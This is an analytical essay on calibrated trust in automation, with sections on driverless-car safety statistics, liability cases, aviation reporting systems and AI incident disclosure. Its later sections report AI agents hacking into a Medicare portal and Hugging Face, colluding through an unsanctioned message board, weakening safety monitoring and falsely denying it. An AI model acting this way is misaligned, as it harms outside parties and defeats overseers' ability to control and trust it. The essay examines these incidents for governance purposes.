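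Some scholars object that people cannot trust machines in the full sense. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen, in *Trustworthy AI*, argue that trust relies on a relationship between humans that does not strictly carry over to machines. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, in *Trustworthy humans and machines*, separate dependability, which a machine can have, from trustworthiness, which they look for in the people who design and operate it. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom trusting means accepting that others could show us ill will while not expecting them to. Because a brake has no will, its failure can disappoint its owner, but only a person, such as a mechanic who skipped the inspection, can betray the owner's trust.

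The objection is right about blame, but people still have to decide whether to depend on machines. The distinction also helps sort the evidence. Failure rates show whether a car is dependable. To judge its operator, people need to know about competence, integrity and benevolence, the three qualities that Degli-Esposti and Arroyo emphasise.

In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet (six metres) in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, partly because the regulator believed that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Engineers could correct the software, but the regulator would still have to decide whether to believe the company's next report.

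### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust should match what a system can do, which they called calibration, so more trust is not always better. They argued that trust should also vary with differences in the system's ability, and apply to particular functions and situations rather than to the machine as a whole.

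Suppose a driver-assistance system handles 99% of hazards in clear weather and 60% in fog, and one hazard in ten occurs in fog. It then handles about 95% of hazards overall. A driver who always expects 95% is right on average, but trusts the system slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in fog.

Too much trust leads to over-reliance, in which people stop checking the machine or follow its mistakes. Too little trust leads to disuse, in which they ignore or switch off a machine that would have helped. Human supervision does not rule out either failure, because people can wrongly trust a machine or wrongly overrule it, as Slosser and colleagues point out.

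Over-reliance is hard to notice when a system works well. Weyer (2017), in *Digitale Transformation und öffentliche Sicherheit*, cites the psychologist Dietrich Manzey's point that the more reliable a system is, the less often careless monitoring has consequences. If a system misses a hazard once in 10,000 trips, a driver who makes two trips a day and has stopped watching the road will go almost 14 years, on average, before encountering a missed hazard. By then the driver may also be out of practice. The pilots Weyer interviewed saw themselves more as managers of a complex system than as flyers, yet in an emergency they would need skills they seldom use in normal flight.

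People may also hand over more responsibility to automation than its designers intended. In Weyer's laboratory, participants shared control of a simulated car with an assistance system. They were told to complete laps, keep to speed limits and avoid accidents, whichever tasks the system took over. Many nevertheless assumed that a system that steered or controlled the speed had also taken over some of these goals. A driver who thinks the car is responsible for avoiding accidents may stop watching for hazards, even if the system was designed only to steer.

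In an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016), a robot guided 26 people to a room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. When the researchers then staged a fire emergency, all 26 followed the robot. Participants may have assumed that the researchers would not let them come to harm, but this does not fully explain why the robot's poor performance minutes earlier had so little effect.

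Airline passengers can also trust automation too little. In *From Fear to Trust*, Wynns and Amir (2024) found that passengers were most averse to autopilots in low visibility and night landings, where autopilots have proven safety advantages. In a preregistered experiment with 1,208 people, passengers felt safer after reading a description of pilots and autopilot as a team, apparently because they saw the pilots as active supervisors. This fits Giddens's account, since the description puts a person back at the access point. But the description makes trust more accurate only if the autopilot is safe, and it could make people too confident in a bad one.

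### False alarms, unexplained behaviour and rare failures

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose one situation in 100,000 is dangerous, and the system detects every danger but gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless situations. In 100,000 situations, it will sound about 101 times and be right once. Designers can reduce the false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more dangers.

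Users who don't understand this trade-off may conclude that the system is broken. Weyer warns that if a ground proximity warning sounds too often without reason, crews could switch it off, even though it might save their lives. Weyer (2008), in *Management hochautomatisierter hybrider Systeme*, notes that TCAS also produces false alarms, which force pilots to be more attentive.

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. They found that people performed worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. This threshold is an average across laboratory tasks, not a safe minimum for aircraft or cars, where one missed warning can kill people.

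Unexplained behaviour damages trust in a different way, because users cannot tell which situations the problem affects. In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus landed in Warsaw in conditions its designers had not foreseen. An automatic safeguard delayed the braking systems, the aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. Pilots who understand the safeguard can work out which landings are risky, but those who know only that the brakes did not respond have reason to doubt every landing.

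This also makes it harder to say how much trust people should lose after a single failure. Suppose a car completes 1,000 trips without failing, then fails once. A standard estimate of its failure rate, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, rises only from about 0.1% to 0.2% per trip. People often react more strongly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. That reaction left people worse off in the experiments, but it can be sensible on the road. If a car drives into floodwater that any human would have avoided, the failure suggests that it may handle other unusual situations badly too.

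A machine's performance seems to affect trust more than its user's personality does. A 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots by Peter Hancock and colleagues found that the factors tested in experiments had an average effect on trust of 0.71 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person in the condition that favours trust will trust the robot more than a randomly chosen person in the other condition about 69% of the time. The robot's performance and attributes had the most influence, its surroundings had a moderate influence, and there was little evidence that users' characteristics mattered. Much of this research measured short encounters in laboratories, so it is weaker evidence about trust that people build over years.

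### What pilots and drivers report

In the summer of 2008, Weyer surveyed professional pilots online with the help of a pilot-training network and the German pilots' union. Of 278 replies, 199 were usable. The respondents had flown 7,254 hours on average, and more than three quarters worked for Lufthansa or Eurowings.

Weyer measured "confidence in hybrid collaboration" by asking how far pilots agreed with six statements, on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements were roughly these:

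- Flying today consists mostly of routines.
- Without technical support systems, a pilot feels unprotected.
- The pilot monitors the system and takes direct control only when something undesirable happens.
- Pilots are increasingly becoming system managers.
- The job is more to program the flight computer than to steer by hand.
- Pilots are increasingly becoming machine operators.

The average was 4.37, well above the midpoint of 3.5, and Weyer concluded that pilots had great confidence in working with automation. But none of the six statements was about whether pilots trusted it, and a pilot who deeply regretted having become a machine operator could agree with all of them. The score is good evidence that pilots thought their job had changed, but much weaker evidence that they were comfortable with the change.

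Weyer then tested which other attitudes and circumstances were associated with a high confidence score. A coefficient of 0.37 in the table means that pilots one standard deviation higher on that factor scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on confidence, other things being equal.

| Factor | Coefficient | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a change in the roles of people and machines | 0.37 | yes |
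| Seeing the automation as an equal partner | 0.23 | yes |
| Flying long-haul | −0.16 | yes |
| Flying a Boeing | −0.10 | no |
| Wanting humans to have the last word | −0.08 | no |
| Finding the aircraft complex | −0.03 | no |

The strongest result may partly reflect the questionnaire, since pilots who say that roles have changed will naturally agree that pilots are becoming system managers. The result for complexity is more informative. Pilots who found their aircraft complex scored about the same as the others, although critics of automation often assume that complicated aircraft undermine pilots' confidence.

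Almost all the pilots thought a human should always have the last word (an average of 5.75 out of 6), although the rules had required them to follow collision advisories since 2003. Pilots who discussed the results with Weyer saw no conflict between claiming final authority and temporarily giving it up.

Pilots of regional jets scored higher than those of Airbus and Boeing aircraft. Weyer suspects that frequent take-offs and landings give regional pilots more practice with the automation. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, an older survey by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward of Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a US airline, found that pilots with more experience of automation felt more comfortable with it. Neither survey followed the same pilots over time, so those who disliked automation may have moved to other aircraft or left.

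Weyer also surveyed 118 drivers in 2010, whose cars had six assistance systems on average. Drivers with more systems felt more in control, contrary to the fear that automation makes people feel powerless. Weyer concludes that drivers' general attitude to technology mattered much more than bad experiences, but the correlations with felt control were almost equally strong, at 0.33 for attitude and −0.31 for bad experiences. Only 15.5% of drivers reported occasional or frequent malfunctions, but these seem to have mattered a good deal to the few who had them.

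Drivers were much warier of giving up control entirely. None of them expected cars in 2020 to do all the steering. The American motoring association AAA found in early 2025 that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year earlier, while about six in ten were afraid to. These figures cannot be compared directly with the pilots' scores, because the questions differ and a pilot can usually take over. Every pilot in Weyer's survey also worked with automation, while most of AAA's respondents had probably never been in a driverless car.

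### How many miles would justify trust

Surveys measure how much people trust a machine, but judging how much trust is justified requires its safety record. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers on fatal accidents takes a very long record, because such accidents are rare even with human drivers.

If a fleet has a constant rate of fatal accidents per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without one is:

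P = e^(−rate × n)

The probability of driving n miles without a fatal accident falls to 5% when the rate of fatal accidents per mile × n is about 3. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so after n miles without a fatal accident, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This is much more than the 30 million miles given by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who assumed a human rate about three times as high and asked for less certainty.

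Even a very safe fleet could fail this test. If its true rate were a tenth of the human one, it would still have about a 26% chance of at least one fatal accident in 275 million miles, and would then have to drive further:

| Fatal accidents so far | Upper bound after 270 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to match 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.76 | 435 million |
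| 2 | 2.33 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.87 | 711 million |

Waymo's fleet had driven just over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. But its cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and another car then hit the rider.

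Both crashes count toward the fleet's rate, even though the Waymos do not appear to have caused either, because the human rate of 1.09 also includes deaths in crashes that the driver did nothing to cause. Excluding such crashes for only one side would bias the comparison. With two fatal crashes, the fleet's observed rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles. That is below the human rate, but the upper bound is more than twice the human rate, so deaths alone cannot yet show that these cars are safer than human drivers.

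The figure for human drivers is also an imperfect benchmark because it covers every kind of US road, while Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's data come only from urban roads the company has mapped in advance. A fair comparison needs the death rate of human drivers on the same streets.

### What the crash records show

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide useful evidence sooner. Waymo reports that over those 270 million miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

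The first two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes (3.8 per million miles), while the fleet had about 185 (0.7 per million miles). Chance could plausibly move the fleet's number by about 27 in either direction, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%, so luck cannot explain the difference. The advantage has also lasted as the fleet has grown. A peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles, summarised in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

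These numbers come from the company's own analysis, so an outside check is valuable. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, published a study of about 50 million miles. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

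A fair comparison of automated and human drivers takes more than counting crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Companies report crashes under a federal order, whereas human drivers may never report a minor one, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo (2025) notes that an amendment to the order took effect in June 2025, so a shift in the numbers around that time may come from the change in reporting rules.

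Still, these problems would have to be very large to cancel a reduction of 68% or 82%. On the streets where they operate, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. This is no evidence about other companies' driverless cars, and little evidence about the blocked ambulances and school-bus violations, most of which caused no crash.

### What a software update changes

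All these calculations assume that the fleet drives the same way throughout, but its software changes often. Engin (2025) observes in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* that an approved AI system may behave quite differently after a later modification. Strictly, the miles driven with one version of the software are evidence only about that version.

Waymo's total mileage rose from about 220 million at the end of March 2026 to about 270 million at the end of June. At that pace, if the company released a new version of its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on a version's death rate would be 18 per 100 million miles, more than 16 times the human rate, so no version would drive far enough to show that its death rate was as low as that of human drivers.

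It would be too strict to ignore the earlier miles, since most of the software usually stays the same. One compromise is to count them at a discount:

effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

Here w ranges from 0, if the old record is no evidence about the new version, to 1, if nothing relevant has changed. With 17 million new miles, 270 million old ones and w = 0.5, the effective distance is 152 million miles. Choosing w is difficult. Few outsiders, for example, would have guessed that Waymo's new prediction method of August 2025 made its cars' earlier record with school buses unreliable.

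Injury data can reveal some bad updates quickly. At the usual rate for Waymo's fleet, a software version that drives 17 million miles should have about 11 or 12 injury crashes. If it were as dangerous as human drivers, it would have about 65, and the company would notice within weeks. A fault that appears only in rare situations could remain hidden for much longer. Crash statistics also become available only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Waymo describes its crash statistics as "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its software is ready.

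### How strangers come to rely on a system

A passenger cannot evaluate those methods or choose a value for w. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo argue that transparency gives people little control when they must trust and depend on others who are much more powerful. Publishing crash data helps mainly because researchers and insurers can examine it on the passenger's behalf. Weyer calls this institutionalised trust in a third party, and gives as examples the courts and the TÜV, the German bodies that check whether cars are roadworthy.

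A licence keeps out those who fail a test, and the authorities can take it away later. A driving test for people can be kept under an hour because examiners can assume that someone who merges and parks competently will also recognise a flooded road, even though the test didn't include one. They can't assume this of software, as Waymo's trouble with flooded lanes showed. A licence for an automated car therefore has to rest on much broader evidence and specify the conditions it covers. It should also specify which software changes require a new examination.

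Auditors can look at test results, internal reports of near-misses and the reasons for releasing an update, which the public never sees, so they can better judge how much of a system's past record still applies. But an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to provide, or who fears losing the company as a client, may reassure people without protecting them.

Insurers have their own reason to judge risk accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate it. They also hold claims records for many human drivers, which makes them useful research partners. Waymo, for example, has worked with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. A passenger who knows that an insurer has covered a fleet at an ordinary price learns something about the fleet's risk without inspecting the cars. But the price reflects only what the insurer expects to pay, and some harms cost it nothing, as may have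 happened when a taxi delayed an ambulance during San Francisco's power failure.

People are wrong to rely on an institution that has not checked what they assume it has checked. Airlines and passengers accepted the Boeing 737 MAX because the FAA had certified it. Boeing had left the software involved in both crashes out of the pilots' manuals. Meylan (2021) interviewed eight pilots about the aircraft. Six said their view of the FAA had changed, largely because it had lost credibility, and most thought less of Boeing. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these views were, but the pilots had good reason for them, because they had relied on the certification of an aircraft with a system they did not know existed.

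## Responsibility, reporting and rule changes after failures

When an automated system injures someone, the people who relied on it want to know who is responsible and whether it could happen again. Courts decide who pays, while investigators and regulators try to prevent a repeat. These aims can conflict because people who fear punishment have reason to keep quiet about what went wrong.

### Who pays for a crash

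Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product. The defect can be in the making of a single item, in the design or in missing warnings. With driver-assistance software, victims usually argue that the design is defective, because every car of that type runs the same code. In most US states, they have to show that a safer design was feasible.

Operator liability falls on whoever runs the machine. It often depends on carelessness, but German law makes the keeper of a car pay for injuries the car causes, up to a fixed limit, even if nobody was careless. The keeper's insurer normally covers this, and the victim doesn't have to prove anything about the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. But if the insurer finds the defect too expensive to prove, the manufacturer pays nothing, even though it is the company that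 could fix the software.

Juries can also divide the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides died, and Angulo was severely injured.

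In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The main claims about the design, as described in Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), were that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that its system for checking drivers' attention was inadequate. Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective, according to CBT News.

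The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's 33% share came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have since backed Tesla's appeal. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, but would change nothing if it counts the full $129 million.

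The victims in this case were bystanders, but most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Marquette Law School points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. If a bystander and a driver each lost $10 million in crashes with the same split of fault, the manufacturer would owe the bystander $3.3 million but in most states would owe the driver nothing, even though its design contributed just as much to both crashes. Liability therefore gives manufacturers a weaker reason to protect inattentive drivers than to protect the people around them.

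Many cases also end before a jury decides them. In February 2023, a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine blocking a California freeway lane, killing the driver and severely injuring his brother. The judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim proceed. Tesla then settled on confidential terms, according to another Chinese outlet, IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), which describes this as the company's usual practice. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but other drivers learn nothing about the design from it.

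Victims who go to court may struggle to prove a defect in software they cannot inspect. For products sold from 9 December 2026, a new EU directive treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect exists once the victim has shown that it is likely.

### The moral crumple zone

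In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

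Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the driver, Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had neglected the job, but Uber had designed it to consist of watching a machine that seldom needed help, which people are known to do badly.

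Sometimes the nearest human did cause the harm. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. Elish's idea is most useful as a reason to check what the person could have done, with the information and time available, before deciding how much blame they deserve. McGee could easily have left the phone on the floor, but a manufacturer can predict that some drivers won't, which is a good reason to hold both responsible.

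### Responsibility across a network

Some sociologists doubt that responsibility can be divided up like this. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that it arises within a network of people, organisations and machines, and that no single member can fully assume it. Their example is a boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder who gets a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and alerts him when his stress rises. His therapists depend on sensor data they only partly understand, the engineers depend on what therapists know about compulsions, and the boy's reactions change what the software learns. If the wristband makes him worse, each of them may have contributed without being able to foresee the result.

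Kropp and Renner distinguish accountability, which means answering for what has happened, from responsibility, which means making sure the right things happen from now on. They warn that in a network of people, everyone may assume someone else is taking care of the problem. They offer seven guidelines to counter this. For example, designs should stay open to revision, developers should keep checking their models against experience, and users should still be able to decide without the device.

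Their argument is convincing about prevention, because the Tempe crash involved a distracted driver, a classification fault, disabled brakes and a staffing decision, and correcting any of these might have saved Herzberg. It is less convincing about accountability, because the Miami jury faced both human and technical causes and still assigned shares of 67% and 33%. Another jury might have chosen different figures, but these established who owed Angulo money. The paper does not claim to settle how to organise responsibility. It also points out that people, never the AI, authorise the use of AI, so someone can always answer for that decision.

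### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

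Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no such power, began collecting the reports for the FAA. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report errors and hazards, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally won't impose a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

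NASA has received about two million reports, but they cannot show how common a hazard is. If reports of one kind double, the hazard may have become more common, or pilots may have become more willing to report it. The reports are more useful for discovering that a problem exists and why a competent person made a particular mistake.

### Mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has instead ordered companies since 2021 to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. For driverless cars, the deadline is now five days if a crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Companies report many lesser crashes monthly. An assistance system counts as involved if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't leave out a crash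 because the system switched itself off just before impact.

The order produces more complete data than voluntary reporting, but only about crashes. A company does not have to report under it when a taxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, though a pilot could report a comparable close call to NASA. The regulator also relies on the company's own account of a crash. Cruise's first reports on the pedestrian in San Francisco left out that its taxi had dragged her, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

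### AI agents and the Medicare breach

Developers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had no comparable system when a series of break-ins came to light in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) counted 19 published cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents by mid-October.

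One of OpenAI's cases involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal, where it retrieved public and non-public data.

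| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
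| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies know of it | 92 |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach, which it did by searching billions of training and evaluation runs. That delay was a monitoring failure. OpenAI then waited another 29 days to report the breach, which is harder to excuse because it knew of a hole in a government server that others could have used. It sent its report to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the message waited for almost 36 hours. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information. The company apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The following week, its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that it had introduced new preventive measures (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite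 at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

The government's own procedures also worked badly. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but it also found that officials had designed their procedures for malicious attacks. Nobody had intended this incident, and uncertainty about how new it was kept the government from considering its wider implications early on.

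The review recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reports with a deadline. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, though according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations created no reporting duty or start date. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the planned standards would require companies to quickly report incidents such as "misaligned behavior", behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. This duty could be hard to enforce because the developer knows best what it intended. Unauthorised access to someone else's computer is easier to establish, and the computer's owner needs to know about it regardless of what the developer intended.

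Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain critical incidents within 15 days. The law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so developers would probably not have to report a quiet intrusion into a statistics portal.

AI developers could borrow from both older systems. Their employees would benefit from a confidential channel like NASA's, since they may notice a risky practice long before it causes harm. For intrusions, a fixed reporting deadline makes more sense, because the victim has to fix the vulnerability. Investigators will also need the agent's logs, since they can't rely on the agent's account as they might on a pilot's. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

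### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

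Negligence law usually holds people liable only for kinds of harm they should have foreseen. OpenAI could argue that nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise themselves in this way, but courts often require a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A company that tests how well its agents can hack has an obvious reason to expect them to try, and to make sure they can't reach real targets.

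The Medicare breach had already happened by then, but OpenAI apparently had not noticed it. The breach is therefore poor evidence of what the company knew in July, though California could use it to argue that the company was not watching its agents closely enough.

No driver or customer stood between OpenAI and its agents, so no one is an obvious moral crumple zone. Criminal law is harder to apply in such cases, because many offences require intent and perhaps no employee intended the break-in. Australian officials have suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit it if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

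Lawsuits can force a company to release internal documents that it would never publish. They may also make other developers more careful about what they admit. If disclosure remains voluntary and courts hold it against the companies that disclose, keeping quiet becomes the safer choice. Requiring companies to report, with penalties for those that don't, would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet.

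### From a report to a new rule

Even a thorough report can help prevent another failure only if someone with the power to change the rule acts on it. On 31 January 2001, a Japanese trainee controller confused two flight numbers and told the wrong Japan Airlines jet to descend. That jet's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but its captain followed the controller. The other jet was also descending, following its own TCAS. The jets, carrying 677 people in total, narrowly missed each other, and about 100 people were injured when one of the pilots swerved to avoid a collision.

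Contradictory instructions from TCAS and a controller also contributed to the Überlingen collision 17 months later. ICAO changed the rule in November 2003, nearly three years after the near miss. Japanese prosecutors charged the trainee and the supervisor, and the Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 2010. The two had made a serious mistake, but convicting them did not clarify which instruction pilots should follow. It also gave other controllers a reason to be cautious about admitting errors.

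A rule needs to change after an accident if competent people could follow it and still collide. If the harm occurred because someone broke a clear and workable rule, the authorities should usually keep the rule, but they still have to find out whether breaking it had become normal.

### Practical drift

Daily practice can depart from the written rules so slowly that nobody notices. Scott Snook, a former US Army officer who studies organisations, called this "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book examines how two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing 26 people.

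In Snook's account, drift begins when planners write strict rules for a dangerous situation. Over time, each unit adapts the rules to its own work, and newcomers learn the changes as normal practice. The changes cause no trouble as long as the units rarely depend on each other. In Iraq, fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone before any other allied aircraft entered, but the Army's helicopters had regularly entered first. The helicopters also used a different radio frequency and an identification code that was wrong for the zone.

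Then a situation arises in which the units do depend on each other, and each assumes the others are following the written rules. The fighter pilots did not expect friendly helicopters in the zone, got no valid identification signal and mistook them for Iraqi ones. Controllers in a radar plane had been tracking the helicopters but did not stop the attack. Only one person, an officer on the radar plane, faced a court martial, and the court acquitted him.

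Drift also affected the Zurich control centre before Überlingen. Weyer and Reineke report that the custom of letting one controller rest during quiet nights began when three people were on duty. Staff kept doing this after the shift shrank to two, so a previously harmless habit left one person working alone.

Snook's theory rests mainly on one accident, and anyone who looks back after a disaster will find broken rules. Many organisations break rules every day without harm, and employees who follow every rule exactly can bring a service to a halt. Drift from the rules is dangerous mainly when others still rely on the original rule. Managers who discover it should either restore the rule or rewrite it and tell everyone affected.

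People may drift from the rules for using an automated system even when the software still follows its instructions. For example, a driver-assistance system may depend on the driver watching the road, while its owner has got used to checking messages on the way to work. Automation also makes drift easier to detect, because companies can compare recorded behaviour with the written rules. They could measure how long drivers look away from the road and whether this increases in the months after they buy the car.

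### Fifteen years of trial

Companies and authorities cannot discover all these problems in advance. Weyer's idea of an experiment on society comes from his work with the sociologist Wolfgang Krohn in the late 1980s, which described society as a laboratory. The estimate of about 15 years came from case studies in aviation, road traffic and military technology. Weyer and Reineke expected the institutions around a new technology to take longer.

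How well the figure fits depends on the start and end dates. By Weyer's dates, TCAS took 12 years from its first test flight in 1982 to the version that US airlines had to carry in 1994. The rule that pilots must follow it came in 2003, after 21 years, and standards bodies approved the improved reversals in 2008, after 26. If the count starts with the first collision-warning device in 1961, even the 1994 version took 33 years. For driverless cars, a 15-year period ends in 2024 if it starts with Google's project in 2009, or in 2035 if it starts with Waymo's first driverless service for the general public in 2020.

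A claim this flexible is hard to refute, and case studies of technologies that eventually worked will tend to leave out those that people abandoned. The number is of little use as a forecast for a particular machine. Weyer's distinction between the technology and its institutions is more convincing. Waymo installed its first school-bus update in all affected cars within two weeks, whereas Australia plans to introduce its AI safety law in 2027, the year after the Medicare breach. A company may have replaced its agents several times before a law about them takes effect.

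Weyer also warned that the results of such experiments can be irreversible, because people can rarely abolish a technology after its release. Services that one company runs centrally are easier to withdraw. Deutsche Bahn withdrew its confusing prices within months, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, about a year after the suspension in California. Weyer's warning applies more to software that anyone can copy, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

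Calling all this an experiment may also be too generous, because researchers decide before a trial what to measure and what result would make them stop, and they normally ask participants for consent. Benavides had not agreed to take part in a test of Autopilot. Regulators can't get the consent of everyone on a street, but they can require companies to state in advance which events would make them suspend a service, and to keep records that would reveal those events. Without such records, a failure can go unnoticed, as the Medicare breach did for almost two months.

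## Regulation by a central authority

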